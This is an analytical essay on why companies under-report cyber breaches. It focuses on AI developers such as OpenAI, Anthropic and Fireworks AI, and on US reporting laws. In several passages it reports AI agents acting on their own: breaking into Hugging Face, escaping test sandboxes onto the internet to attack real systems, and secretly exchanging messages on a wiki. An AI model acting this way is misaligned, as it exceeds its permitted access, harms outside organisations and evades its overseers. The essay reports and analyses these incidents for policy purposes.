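Companies in Britain and Canada that didn't report an incident mostly said that it was too small to report or that they had already dealt with it. Far fewer said that reporting would achieve nothing, and fear that reporting would harm the company wasn't among the leading answers. The least common reason listed in the British report was given by 3 per cent, so few businesses can have mentioned bad publicity or lawsuits.

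In the German survey, the most common reason for not reporting was fear of negative consequences, though not mainly the ones lawyers and investors would have in mind. The example given was investigators taking away computers as evidence, which could stop the company working. Concern about the company's image was a separate answer, about as common as the belief that the police wouldn't catch anyone. A company that runs on rented cloud servers has less reason to worry about losing its machines, but it might still fear the disruption of an investigation.

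The surveys asked about different things, which may explain much of the disagreement. The British survey is largely about phishing, while Bitkom's is about espionage, sabotage and data theft, where a company has more to lose. If fear grows with the seriousness of the breach, both results could be right, and fear would be the main obstacle to reporting the breaches that governments most want to hear about. Nobody seems to have tested this by asking the same companies about both minor and serious incidents.

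"Dealt with internally" is also a weak explanation, because a company can repair its systems and still tell the police about the intruder. More than half of the Canadian companies therefore described what they had done, not why they had told nobody. Some may have seen no point in calling. Others may have wanted to keep the matter quiet and chosen the more respectable answer. Even a survey that offered "we were worried about being sued" beside "we sorted it out ourselves" would probably undercount the companies that feared a lawsuit.

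Nor does a company have to be afraid in order to stay silent. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments*, model companies deciding whether to share what they know about attacks with one another. In their simplest example, each company gains an amount *G* from every other company that shares, and loses an amount *L* if it shares itself. If *z* others share, its payoffs are:

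share: *zG* − *L*

stay silent: *zG*

Whatever the others do, a company is better off by *L*, the cost of sharing, if it stays silent. With five companies, if each report is worth $10 million to every other company and *L* is $20 million, each ends up with $20 million if they all share and nothing if none does. A company that stays silent while the other four share gets $40 million. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, silence is the better choice for any *L* above zero, so a few days of paperwork would be enough, even without a lawsuit or a lost customer.

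The model describes sharing between companies, so it applies to government reporting only if the agency passes useful warnings on to other companies. Its results are more hopeful when companies deal with each other repeatedly. Naghizadeh and Liu show that sharing can then last if companies care enough about the future and can judge, even unreliably, whether the others are being honest.

### Private companies and listed ones

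None of these surveys or comparisons separates private companies from listed ones. Amir, Levi and Livne's estimate of how rarely companies voluntarily disclose attacks covers only listed companies, so it can't show how private companies compare.

Company size is the nearest substitute. In Canada, 16 per cent of large businesses that had suffered an incident reported it to the police, compared with 12 per cent of small ones. The insurance data show a difference of about a hundredfold, but they measure publicity. Journalists take more interest in large companies, whose breaches also affect more people who have to be notified.

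Size is a misleading guide to how much goes unreported at a very large private company. Some of the incidents in the public data came from SEC filings, which most private companies don't have to make. Incidents at a private company with billions in revenue would therefore have fewer ways of entering the database than those at a listed company of the same size, so the factor of about one for large companies may not apply. Insurers could check this fairly easily by marking each policyholder as private or listed and repeating the calculation.

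The insurance data suggest that legal duties affect what becomes public. Wholesalers' incidents were about four times as underreported as those of all companies with the same revenue, while retailers' were less underreported than average. Retailers hold a lot of personal data and have to notify people when they lose it, whereas wholesalers deal mainly with other businesses. This can't be the whole explanation, because manufacturers also sell largely to businesses, yet their incidents were among the least underreported. Ransomware was more underreported than ordinary hacking, perhaps because locking files doesn't in itself expose anyone's personal data.

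### When nothing stops working

Spies, unlike ransomware gangs, try not to disrupt the systems they break into, so records of disruptive attacks contain very little espionage. All five cyber-attacks that English health organisations reported under the NIS rules in 2024 were ransomware, and Ali and Hicks estimate ransomware's share across British healthcare at 83 to 92 per cent. But the NCSC's figures for the following year indicate that only about 10 per cent of the significant and highly significant incidents it handled were ransomware.

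Warnings published by intelligence and security agencies also differ from the regulators' records, and show that governments know of cases that a register of outages would miss. Ali and Hicks examined the advisories that CISA issued in 2024, some of them jointly with British and Australian agencies. Fourteen described real attacks, of which five were espionage and five ransomware. The agencies chose which attacks to publicise, so these counts don't measure how common espionage is.

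The German figures suggest that many victims of theft and spying aren't sure they are victims. Bitkom's *Wirtschaftsschutz 2026* (2026) covers 1,003 companies with at least ten employees. In the previous 12 months, 67 per cent had definitely suffered theft, industrial espionage or sabotage, and another 29 per cent suspected they had. A year earlier the shares were 87 and 10 per cent. The threat can hardly have changed that much in a year, so some of the shift may come from how people answered. But if almost a third of apparent victims only suspect an attack, it is hard to say what they failed to report.

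Among the companies that were sure, 37 per cent traced at least one incident to a foreign intelligence service, up from 7 per cent in 2023. Half of the companies that knew something about who had attacked them, or from where, had information from the authorities, compared with 24 per cent in 2024. Some of these companies may have reported the attack first and received the information in return. In other cases the authorities may have known of the attack before the company did, and a failure to report it would then have hidden much less from them. Bitkom doesn't give the order of events.

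The Hive comparison worked because the FBI could read the attackers' own list of victims. Repeating it for espionage would require a similar list from a foreign intelligence service. A government that obtained one would have good reason to keep it secret, since publishing even the percentage of victims that reported might reveal that it had been inside that service's systems.

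## What AI companies have done, and how far the research applies to them

Outsiders can judge AI companies only by the breaches that have become public. There are few of these, and many involve OpenAI, partly because journalists watch it closely. Still, the record for several includes dates, who the company told and the reasons it gave.

### OpenAI in 2023 and 2025

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting that April, and the board knew too, but the executives did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law-enforcement agency. The breach became public in July 2024, when the New York Times published an account from two anonymous sources. The Star also ran the account,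 as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

According to those sources, the executives didn't tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives saw no threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government.

The first reason fits the law, since breach-notification laws cover personal data, not design secrets. The second is weaker because OpenAI reached its conclusion, which may still have been right, without asking the FBI. The FBI can compare an intruder's methods with those of known state groups, which a company usually can't do. Neither reason explains what OpenAI would have lost by making a confidential phone call. Executives could have given these reasons whether they sincerely thought the breach was minor or feared publicity.

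Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI manager who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo after the breach arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report that the alleged leak was to journalists. An OpenAI spokesperson said the concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

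According to press reports, Aschenbrenner's memo was about weak defences, not the decision to keep the FBI out. The Center for AI Policy, an outside advocacy group, criticised that decision once it became known. In *OpenAI's Undisclosed Security Breach* (2024), the group argued that OpenAI's silence towards the government suggested the company could not be trusted to admit its mistakes, and asked Congress for a mandatory notification law.

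OpenAI handled a much less valuable loss very differently in November 2025, after an attacker stole data on its users from Mixpanel, its analytics supplier. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel became aware of the attack on 9 November, though SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) dates the discovery to 8 November. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, then sent it the stolen dataset on 25 November.

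OpenAI announced the breach the next day and began contacting affected users. The attacker may have taken their names, email addresses, rough locations and browser details, but no passwords, conversations or payment details. The announcement at first mentioned only users of OpenAI's developer platform, but in December OpenAI corrected it to add that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users. The announcement doesn't mention a report to any government body.

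OpenAI told the public about the theft of some email addresses within a day of receiving the data, but never announced the theft of its own designs. A company that has to write to every affected user can't keep a breach secret for long. Admitting the email breach also carried little risk, because the fault lay with a supplier, and OpenAI stressed that nobody had entered its own systems. But OpenAI was much more prominent in 2025 than in early 2023 and had more reason to expect exposure, so the two cases can't prove that the type of data explains why it disclosed one theft and not the other.

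### Access to Mythos and a hidden recorder

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyber-attacks. A small group from a private online forum got in on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reports that the group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Published accounts describe the group using the model, not copying its weights.

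Bloomberg revealed the access on 21 April, after the group had supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic replied that it was "investigating a report" of unauthorised access through a vendor. According to The Next Web, it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond the vendor's systems. The phrase "investigating a report" suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic learned of the access from Bloomberg. If so, Anthropic had not been concealing it, and the case is evidence of poor detection.

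Anthropic later revoked the access, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC. The bulletin cites Reuters as its source for the incident. The state might have learned of it from the news, but officials may prefer to cite a public source in a document they intend to circulate.

OpenAI did report a listening device to the FBI in the autumn of 2026, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). On 30 September, someone found an audio recorder in one of its conference rooms, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI used its own models to identify the device and traced it to an engineer before it went to the FBI. Agents arrested the engineer on 9 October, and the charge became public on 13 October. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication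 that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

The hidden microphone threatened the same kind of asset as the 2023 breach, though it was not a computer intrusion in the usual sense. Again, there was no sign that anyone had taken customer data. This time OpenAI had a suspect who still worked in the building, and only the authorities could arrest him. There may also have been a foreign connection. A court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) alleges that the engineer had searched for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He was also in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture.

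OpenAI's legal position had also changed since 2023. On the day the recorder turned up, California subpoenaed the company over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Hiding something new is much riskier for a company that is already under investigation.

The recorder case also shows how a confidential report can become public without a leak. The FBI investigates to bring charges, which are normally public. Prosecutors didn't name OpenAI in the complaint, but the company confirmed its involvement in a statement, and the whole sequence took 13 days.

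### Companies that disclosed early

Fireworks AI, a private company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers the first breach, which it announces early that month |
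| 23 October | Criminals attack a cloud provider that hosts its research machines |
| 24 October | The intruders reach Fireworks' development machines |
| 2 November | Fireworks notifies Notion, a software company that uses its service |
| 6 November | Fireworks warns Notion that the intruders may have taken its customers' data |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes an account of both breaches |

Fireworks also notified law enforcement, though it didn't publicly say when. The intruders had reached billing records and datasets and, for a few customers, login secrets and unfinished models. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the company was meanwhile negotiating a funding round that would value it at between $30 billion and $40 billion.

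Hugging Face, which hosts AI models built by others, has twice reported security incidents to the authorities. In 2024 it suspected that someone had accessed secret keys belonging to applications on its platform. It told the affected users, law enforcement and data-protection authorities, but didn't say how many people were involved, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*.

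Hugging Face's second report, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), concerned the attack by OpenAI's agents. It appeared on 16 July, in the same week that the company detected the intrusion. By then Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it still didn't know which AI model had carried it out or whether the intruder had reached any customer's data. Lawyers commonly advise companies to wait for such facts, so Hugging Face took a risk by publishing this early. It had the advantage of being able to present itself entirely as the victim.

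### When the companies' own models broke in

In two episodes in 2026, AI companies announced that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Deciding whether to disclose this differs from deciding whether to report a theft, because the company has to admit what it did to somebody else. The dates are still useful because they show how long companies take to go public.

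The first was the attack on Hugging Face. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's statement, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he had spent the previous 24 hours working with OpenAI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own in 'unprecedented' hack* (2026). Two days later, Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI had declined to comment.

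The second involved Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking abilities. In May 2026, models from four companies reached the public internet during Irregular's tests and broke into real systems. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all the developers concerned in late July and later described the four companies' incidents as the same issue.

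| Company | Ownership at the time | When it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private | About the end of July |
| OpenAI | Private | By 7 August |
| Meta | Listed | First week of August |
| Google | Owned by the listed company Alphabet | 18 September |

On 7 August, Irregular refused to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). A supplier bound by strict confidentiality terms would probably have answered the same way. Google's confirmation came six weeks later.

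These dates cover only public disclosure. Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't answer when Martin asked whether law enforcement had contacted them, so any of the four developers may have spoken to officials confidentially before then. A day before Irregular notified OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute detected separate unusual activity in its own tests of OpenAI's models. OpenAI had nothing to report to the institute about that activity, because the institute, a government body, knew about it first.

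### Private ownership

Most research on breach disclosure covers listed companies. Private companies don't have to file the public notices that the SEC requires of listed ones, so they can more easily keep a breach from the public and should be more likely to do so.

Whether a company is listed has less effect on confidential reports. Neither listed nor private companies have a general duty to report breaches to the FBI. A listed company has one extra reason to do so, because the government can let it delay its public filing.

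The Irregular episode is about the closest this subject comes to a controlled comparison, because four companies learned of the same problem at about the same time. The two private ones disclosed first, the opposite of what private ownership would predict. But four companies are very few, and their models did different things. Google may have needed longer to establish what had happened. OpenAI was already answering questions about Hugging Face and could hardly have hidden another incident of the same type. Still, the comparison suggests that public attention can matter more than whether a company is listed on a stock exchange.

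### Large funding rounds and listings

A company that is about to sell shares has a reason to delay reporting a breach until the money has arrived. OpenAI had this reason in 2023, when Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in January and venture-capital firms reportedly bought shares in April at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion. But nobody has produced evidence that these deals influenced OpenAI's decision to keep the breach quiet, and the reported reasons don't include investors.

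Fireworks disclosed two breaches while it was negotiating a funding round, and the talks continued after the second announcement. Investors had valued it at $17.5 billion in July. A valuation of $30 billion would be $12.5 billion higher. If news of the breaches cut the $30 billion by 3.56 per cent, the average fall after outsiders discovered a hidden attack on a listed company, the reduction would be about $1.1 billion. An AI company growing that fast can easily absorb such a reduction, as long as its main investor doesn't withdraw.

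However, Fireworks had little choice, because the intruders had reached its customers' data and customers such as Notion published notices of their own. Fireworks's conduct is therefore poor evidence of what a company would do if it alone knew about the loss.

Companies preparing for a stock-market listing face stronger pressure to disclose, because a prospectus that misleads buyers can lead to very large claims. Anthropic and OpenAI had both submitted draft prospectuses before they announced the Irregular incidents. An announcement can also complicate a listing. In August, The Week (2026) asked whether the states' investigation would delay OpenAI's listing. OpenAI still appears to be unlisted, but it had set no date before the attack, so the attack may not have affected the timing.

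A funding round probably makes a company more likely to stay silent about a breach for a few weeks, until the deal closes. It is less likely to keep the company silent permanently, especially if investors ask direct questions about security. No known case shows a company delaying a report to government because of a funding round.

### Secrets as the main asset

Of the ways AI companies differ from the businesses researchers usually study, the kind of property they value most probably does the most to discourage them from reporting breaches. When someone copies research notes or model weights, the originals stay on the company's servers and, unlike the theft of card numbers, the copying doesn't lead to fraud that an outsider would notice.

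The known cases mostly fit the pattern that companies are more likely to disclose a breach when it exposes customer data than when it exposes only their own secrets. OpenAI kept quiet about a 2023 breach in which it lost only internal secrets, and its executives reportedly said this was because no customer information had been taken. In the Mixpanel and Fireworks breaches, the intruders took user or customer data, and the companies told the people affected within weeks. The recorder case is an exception, since OpenAI went to the FBI when only its secrets seemed to be at risk.

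The general research may therefore underestimate how often AI companies keep quiet about breaches. Most of the attacks in the share-price study by Amir, Levi and Livne exposed confidential data. Only about a fifth of the Hive gang's victims reported the attack, even though their files were locked and they faced a ransom demand. If so few organisations call the police when they can't work, a company that has lost nothing visible seems even less likely to. But a frontier developer has expert security staff and contacts in government, which many of Hive's victims lacked, so the difference in reporting may be smaller than this comparison suggests.

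### State-backed thieves

A company is more likely to stay publicly silent when a foreign intelligence service steals its model. The service has no reason to demand a ransom or boast about the theft, so the company is under less pressure to say anything publicly. The government may also prefer secrecy while it investigates.

Suspecting a foreign government probably has the opposite effect on confidential reports, making a company more likely to file one. OpenAI's executives reportedly saw no national-security threat in 2023 because they thought the hacker was a private individual, which implies that suspecting a foreign government would have made them more inclined to tell someone. A company attacked by a state also has more to gain from the FBI, which may already know the group, and less reason to be embarrassed, since few businesses can keep out a determined intelligence service.

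This reasoning depends on the company recognising that a state is behind an attack, which can be difficult. Intelligence services can work through criminals, and an early investigation may find only a stolen password and a rented server. If companies report only the attacks that look state-backed, the government won't hear about the best-disguised ones. A company that doesn't want to report a breach can also fairly easily persuade itself that the intruder had no state backing.

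### Attention from the press

Leading AI companies get far more press coverage than most businesses of their size. In the model based on Dye's work, a company has more reason to disclose a breach when outsiders already suspect one, and constant coverage raises suspicion and makes discovery more likely. Bloomberg exposed the access to Mythos within weeks. Despite the coverage, the 2023 breach at OpenAI stayed secret for more than a year.

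Coverage also makes disclosure more burdensome, as OpenAI found after its announcement of 21 July. On 31 July House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked for a briefing, and on 10 August Congressman Greg Casar sent a list of questions. OpenAI answered on 31 August. Two days later Casar (2026) called the answer "insufficient" because OpenAI hadn't released the logs he had asked for. He also said it revealed significant security errors, so the answer had given him new grounds for criticism.

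OpenAI's blog post about the July attack also helped investigators decide what to ask for. In a subpoena, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defined the attack partly by citing the post as it stood on 6 August and a technical report by Hugging Face. The definition also included any unauthorised access by OpenAI's models that month. Lawyers at other companies could reasonably conclude that saying more in public invites more demands for documents.

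Withholding details didn't spare OpenAI bad publicity either. In September, Nolan (2026) reported that the company had stayed quiet for weeks about another affected website, where its agents had exchanged messages. The headline, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, emphasized the silence as much as the agents.

On balance, press attention makes AI companies less likely to keep a breach from the public for long. It may still discourage executives from reporting a breach confidentially to the government if they expect the report to leak. A leak about OpenAI or Anthropic would be international news, while a leak about an ordinary manufacturer might go unnoticed.

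### Employees who know

OpenAI told its whole staff, then several hundred people, about the 2023 breach. Two people, either employees or people they had confided in, were enough to bring the story to the New York Times. AI researchers also often move between rival companies, and some hold strong views about safety, so executives can't rely on loyalty to keep a breach secret for years.

In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, five people familiar with the matter said OpenAI employees had been warning top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022 that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive technical information fairly easily. Anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it keeps its model weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls, and that it invests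 heavily in security.

Executives who fear leaks can tell fewer people about the next breach. That would keep it secret for longer, but it would also exclude engineers who might know how the intruder got in. After OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, his colleagues may have concluded that complaining was risky, whatever the true reason for his dismissal.

Whistleblower law offers limited help. California's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic risk. An employee who reported the theft of a highly capable model might qualify. Someone in Aschenbrenner's position in 2023, worried about design details taken from a forum, would have found it much harder to show such a risk. The SEC's whistleblower rewards apply only if the company has broken securities law, for example by lying to investors about the breach.

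Employees make it harder for a company to keep a breach from the public, but their effect on its decision to call the FBI is less certain. Executives who expect a leak have a good reason to report first, so that the FBI doesn't learn of the breach from a newspaper, but if they think they can keep the news within a small group, they have an equally good reason not to report it to anyone.

### Other reasons for saying nothing

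Companies can't report breaches they haven't noticed, and poor detection explains some of these cases better than fear does. OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible for the July attack only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. The House Democrats complained that OpenAI had seemingly failed to detect the activity in real time. Anthropic apparently heard about the access to Mythos from a journalist, and the four developers in the Irregular episode didn't learn about the May events until late July.

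Competition may be partly responsible. Some employees who had warned OpenAI's leaders concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI has since changed its priorities somewhat. In August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources.

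If the main problem is that companies don't detect intrusions, making reports legally safer will have a limited effect. Suppose companies notice 40 of every 100 intrusions and report half of those, so the government hears of 20. Removing every risk of reporting would raise that to 40 at most. Doubling the number that companies notice would also raise it to 40, even if they still reported only half.

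AI may help companies detect breaches and investigate them faster. Hugging Face used AI to detect the July intrusion and then to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days. If investigations become this quick, companies will find it harder to justify a long silence by saying they don't yet know what the intruder took.

Executives may also honestly believe that a breach is too minor to report. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, was asked about the danger if somebody else owned the company's latest technology. She doubted that it would be hugely harmful ("No, probably not"), though she thought it might help a bad actor later on. If a rival's president could say this about a complete system, OpenAI's executives could sincerely have thought a year earlier that the theft of some forum discussions did not concern the FBI. That view would be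 much harder to defend in 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of its hacking abilities.

Surveys support this explanation for ordinary businesses, which mostly say that the incidents they did not disclose were trivial. But it doesn't fully explain OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI disclosed the theft of email addresses from Mixpanel, even though the addresses mattered less to it than its own designs. Legal duties and the need to warn users explain what OpenAI disclosed better than the size of the loss does. Some executives may also fear that a report would bring government control of their research, but there is little direct evidence of this in the known cases.

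### The cases nobody hears about

A quiet theft by a spy probably wouldn't become public the way these cases did. Two people told a newspaper about OpenAI's 2023 breach. The group that reached Mythos showed a journalist what it had done. An arrest revealed the hidden recorder. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers used Claude Opus 5 to exploit a flaw in a forum and a weakness in OpenAI's login system, and reached internal systems in under 72 hours. An intelligence service that found the same route would have kept it secret.

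The public record also overrepresents companies that disclose breaches, because a breach that a company keeps quiet is included only if someone else exposes it. If AI companies had suffered ten similar breaches, announced three and had one exposed, the public would know of four. Companies would appear to have announced 75% of their breaches, when they had announced only 30%.

Confidential reports create the opposite bias. If a company reports a breach to the FBI and no arrest follows, outsiders may never learn about the report. AI companies may therefore have told governments about more breaches than the public record suggests, and nobody outside government can count them.

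None of these cases involved an outsider known to have copied a frontier developer's weights. The closest comparisons are OpenAI's 2023 breach and the recorder, which both put the company's secrets at risk but apparently not customer data. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the breach, but it reported the recorder. Between the two incidents, OpenAI had become far more valuable and state attorneys general had begun to investigate it. In the recorder case, it could also name a suspect, which a company probably could not do if it found its weights copied to an unknown server.

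## Legal protections for companies that report, and their limits

American law already protects some reports to government, but it rarely protects companies from the lawsuits executives fear most, in which customers and investors sue the company for letting an intruder in. CISA 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share technical details of an attack, and CIRCIA will protect the incident reports that it makes compulsory. Under either law, the report is exempt from public-records requests and the company keeps its legal privilege.

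### What CISA 2015 covers

CISA 2015 applies to cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. An indicator is a detail needed to describe or identify a threat, such as the address an attack came from or the software flaw the intruder used. A defensive measure is a way of detecting or blocking an attack, such as a filter that recognises a malicious file.

Suppose an AI company wants to tell the government that an intruder connected from certain internet addresses, that the intruder copied the weights of an unreleased model, and that managers had twice postponed an upgrade that would have prevented the breach. The addresses are clearly indicators. The copying probably counts too, because the definition includes the harm an incident caused and a description of the information taken. The managers' decision almost certainly doesn't count, because it isn't needed to identify the threat. The act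 therefore doesn't protect the information that plaintiffs would most want.

Immunity from lawsuits also depends on who receives the information. Nobody can sue a company for properly sharing an indicator with another company, or with the federal government through the Department of Homeland Security's system, which accepts submissions by automated feed, web form and email. A company that goes straight to the FBI gets the act's other protections but generally not this immunity. It can avoid the problem by sending the indicators to CISA first, because the act allows follow-up conversations with other agencies about indicators the company has already shared.

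The immunity covers the act of sharing, so it would defeat a lawsuit by a customer whose confidential information was included in the indicators. It does not protect the company from users who sue because the intruder took their data. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

Sharing indicators with the federal government doesn't waive privilege or trade-secret protection. Most courts refuse to allow selective waiver, but Congress has created it for this limited kind of information. Regulators also can't use the indicators to take action against a company's lawful activities. The limit to lawful activities weakens this protection, because a regulator that brings a case over poor security will usually argue that the company broke the law.

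### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress wrote CISA 2015 to last ten years. The law has since lapsed twice, for about six weeks from 1 October 2025 and for a few days around the start of February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Three days before that date, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) still described the law as at risk of expiring.

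The law has supporters in both parties. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously in 2025 to renew it through 2035, but by October 2026 the full House had not taken up the bill. In the Senate, the Republican committee chairman, Rand Paul, has blocked any long renewal that doesn't include his amendment to stop the government from pressing social-media companies to restrict speech. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that thirty-five industry groups have asked Congress to include a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes.

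Paul will lose the chair in January, because Democrats won both chambers in November (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*). Maggie Hassan, one of the committee's most senior Democrats, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension. The law could still lapse for some weeks before the new Congress acts. Information that companies shared while the law was in force would keep its protection, but a company that found an intruder during the lapse, for example on 12 December, would have to share without immunity or wait until Congress renewed the law.

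Lapses may matter less than the industry groups suggest. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. His members already have an arrangement for exchanging information, so they may be the companies least likely to stop.

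Legal immunity did not guarantee sharing even while the law was fully in force. In 2024 the Homeland Security Department's inspector general found that the number of indicators passing through the government's automated system had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency had stopped contributing. Daniel also says that CISA now issues fewer alerts, which he attributes to cuts in money and staff. A company that gets fewer useful warnings back has less reason to share information, whatever its legal protection.

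### What CIRCIA adds

CIRCIA will require the companies it covers to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened. They will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). In return, the statute gives these reports stronger protection than CISA 2015 gives to indicators.

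The most important protection comes from the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, which bars anyone from obtaining the report through discovery or using it in a court or regulatory proceeding. The same protection covers drafts, emails and other records that the company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report, but every other record remains open to discovery.

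Suppose a company's investigators write a memo explaining how an intruder reached its model weights, and engineers use the memo to repair the system. A lawyer then copies two paragraphs into the company's report to CISA. Plaintiffs can't get the report, but they can ask for the memo, and the company can withhold it only if it is privileged or work product. Plaintiffs can also ask an engineer under oath whether the server was unpatched. CIRCIA would not have protected Capital One's forensic report, because that report had several uses besides informing the government.

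The "sole purpose" test is strict. If the board read the draft report while deciding what to tell investors, plaintiffs could argue that the draft had a second purpose. A careful company would keep the drafts within a small group and write separate papers for the board, but plaintiffs could obtain those papers in discovery unless they were privileged.

CIRCIA's other protections are narrower than they first appear:

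- A court must dismiss a lawsuit over a required report, but only if the suit is based solely on the company having submitted it. This would stop a customer suing over a breach of confidentiality, but not a user suing over stolen data.
- Regulators can't use information against the company if they obtained it solely through the report. If a newspaper or a customer tells them the same thing, they can act on it.
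- The ban on regulatory use doesn't apply to a regulator that expressly accepts reports to CISA in place of its own.
- CISA must remove the victim's name before it shares information from a required report with other companies or the public, but it can give federal investigators the full report.

If a regulator lets a company file one report to satisfy both it and CISA, the company has less paperwork but loses its protection from that regulator, because of the exception for regulators that accept CISA's reports. Companies have long complained about having to report the same breach to several agencies. According to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting the new rule around existing ones.

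CIRCIA encourages companies to report mostly by making it safer than not reporting. It sets no fine for failing to report. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it can ask for information, and an answer at that stage has the same protection as a report. If the company doesn't answer, CISA can issue a subpoena and can pass what it learns that way to prosecutors and regulators.

### Protection for voluntary reports

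The exemption from public-records laws and the rule against waiver also cover incident reports that companies voluntarily send to CISA. The ban on using a report in court should cover voluntary reports too, because it applies to any report submitted under that part of the statute. Congress delayed CIRCIA's requirements until the final rule takes effect, but it doesn't appear to have delayed these protections. An AI company may therefore already be safer filing a written report with CISA than giving the same report to the FBI.

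CIRCIA also requires any federal agency that receives an incident report to pass it to CISA within 24 hours, so a company that tells only the FBI can't count on keeping the report from CISA. It is unclear whether a report forwarded this way would get the same protection in court, since the statute refers to reports submitted to CISA. A company can avoid this uncertainty by sending its written account directly to CISA and giving the FBI a short factual notice.

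A third law, a 2002 provision of the U.S. Code, might also help. It protects information about critical infrastructure that a company volunteers to the government, if the company marks it with a statement claiming protection. Nobody can directly use information submitted in good faith in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent, and submitting it doesn't waive privilege. The law has no expiry date. But it was written for systems whose failure would cripple the country, such as power grids, so it may not cover the copying of a model, which still works afterward.

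### Whether CIRCIA will cover AI companies

CIRCIA applies to companies in 16 critical infrastructure sectors. AI isn't one of them, but information technology is. Under the rule that CISA proposed in 2024, a company in any of these sectors would have to report if it exceeded the small-business size limit or met certain other criteria. That limit is about $47 million in annual revenue for most software publishers, so a large frontier developer would very probably be covered. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations.

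The proposed rule would also cover more kinds of incident than the state AI laws do. A company would have to report a "substantial loss of confidentiality" of its information systems even if no one was hurt. The theft of a frontier model's weights would almost certainly qualify. If the final rule keeps these terms, companies will have to report weight thefts that injure no one, which the California, New York and Illinois laws leave out.

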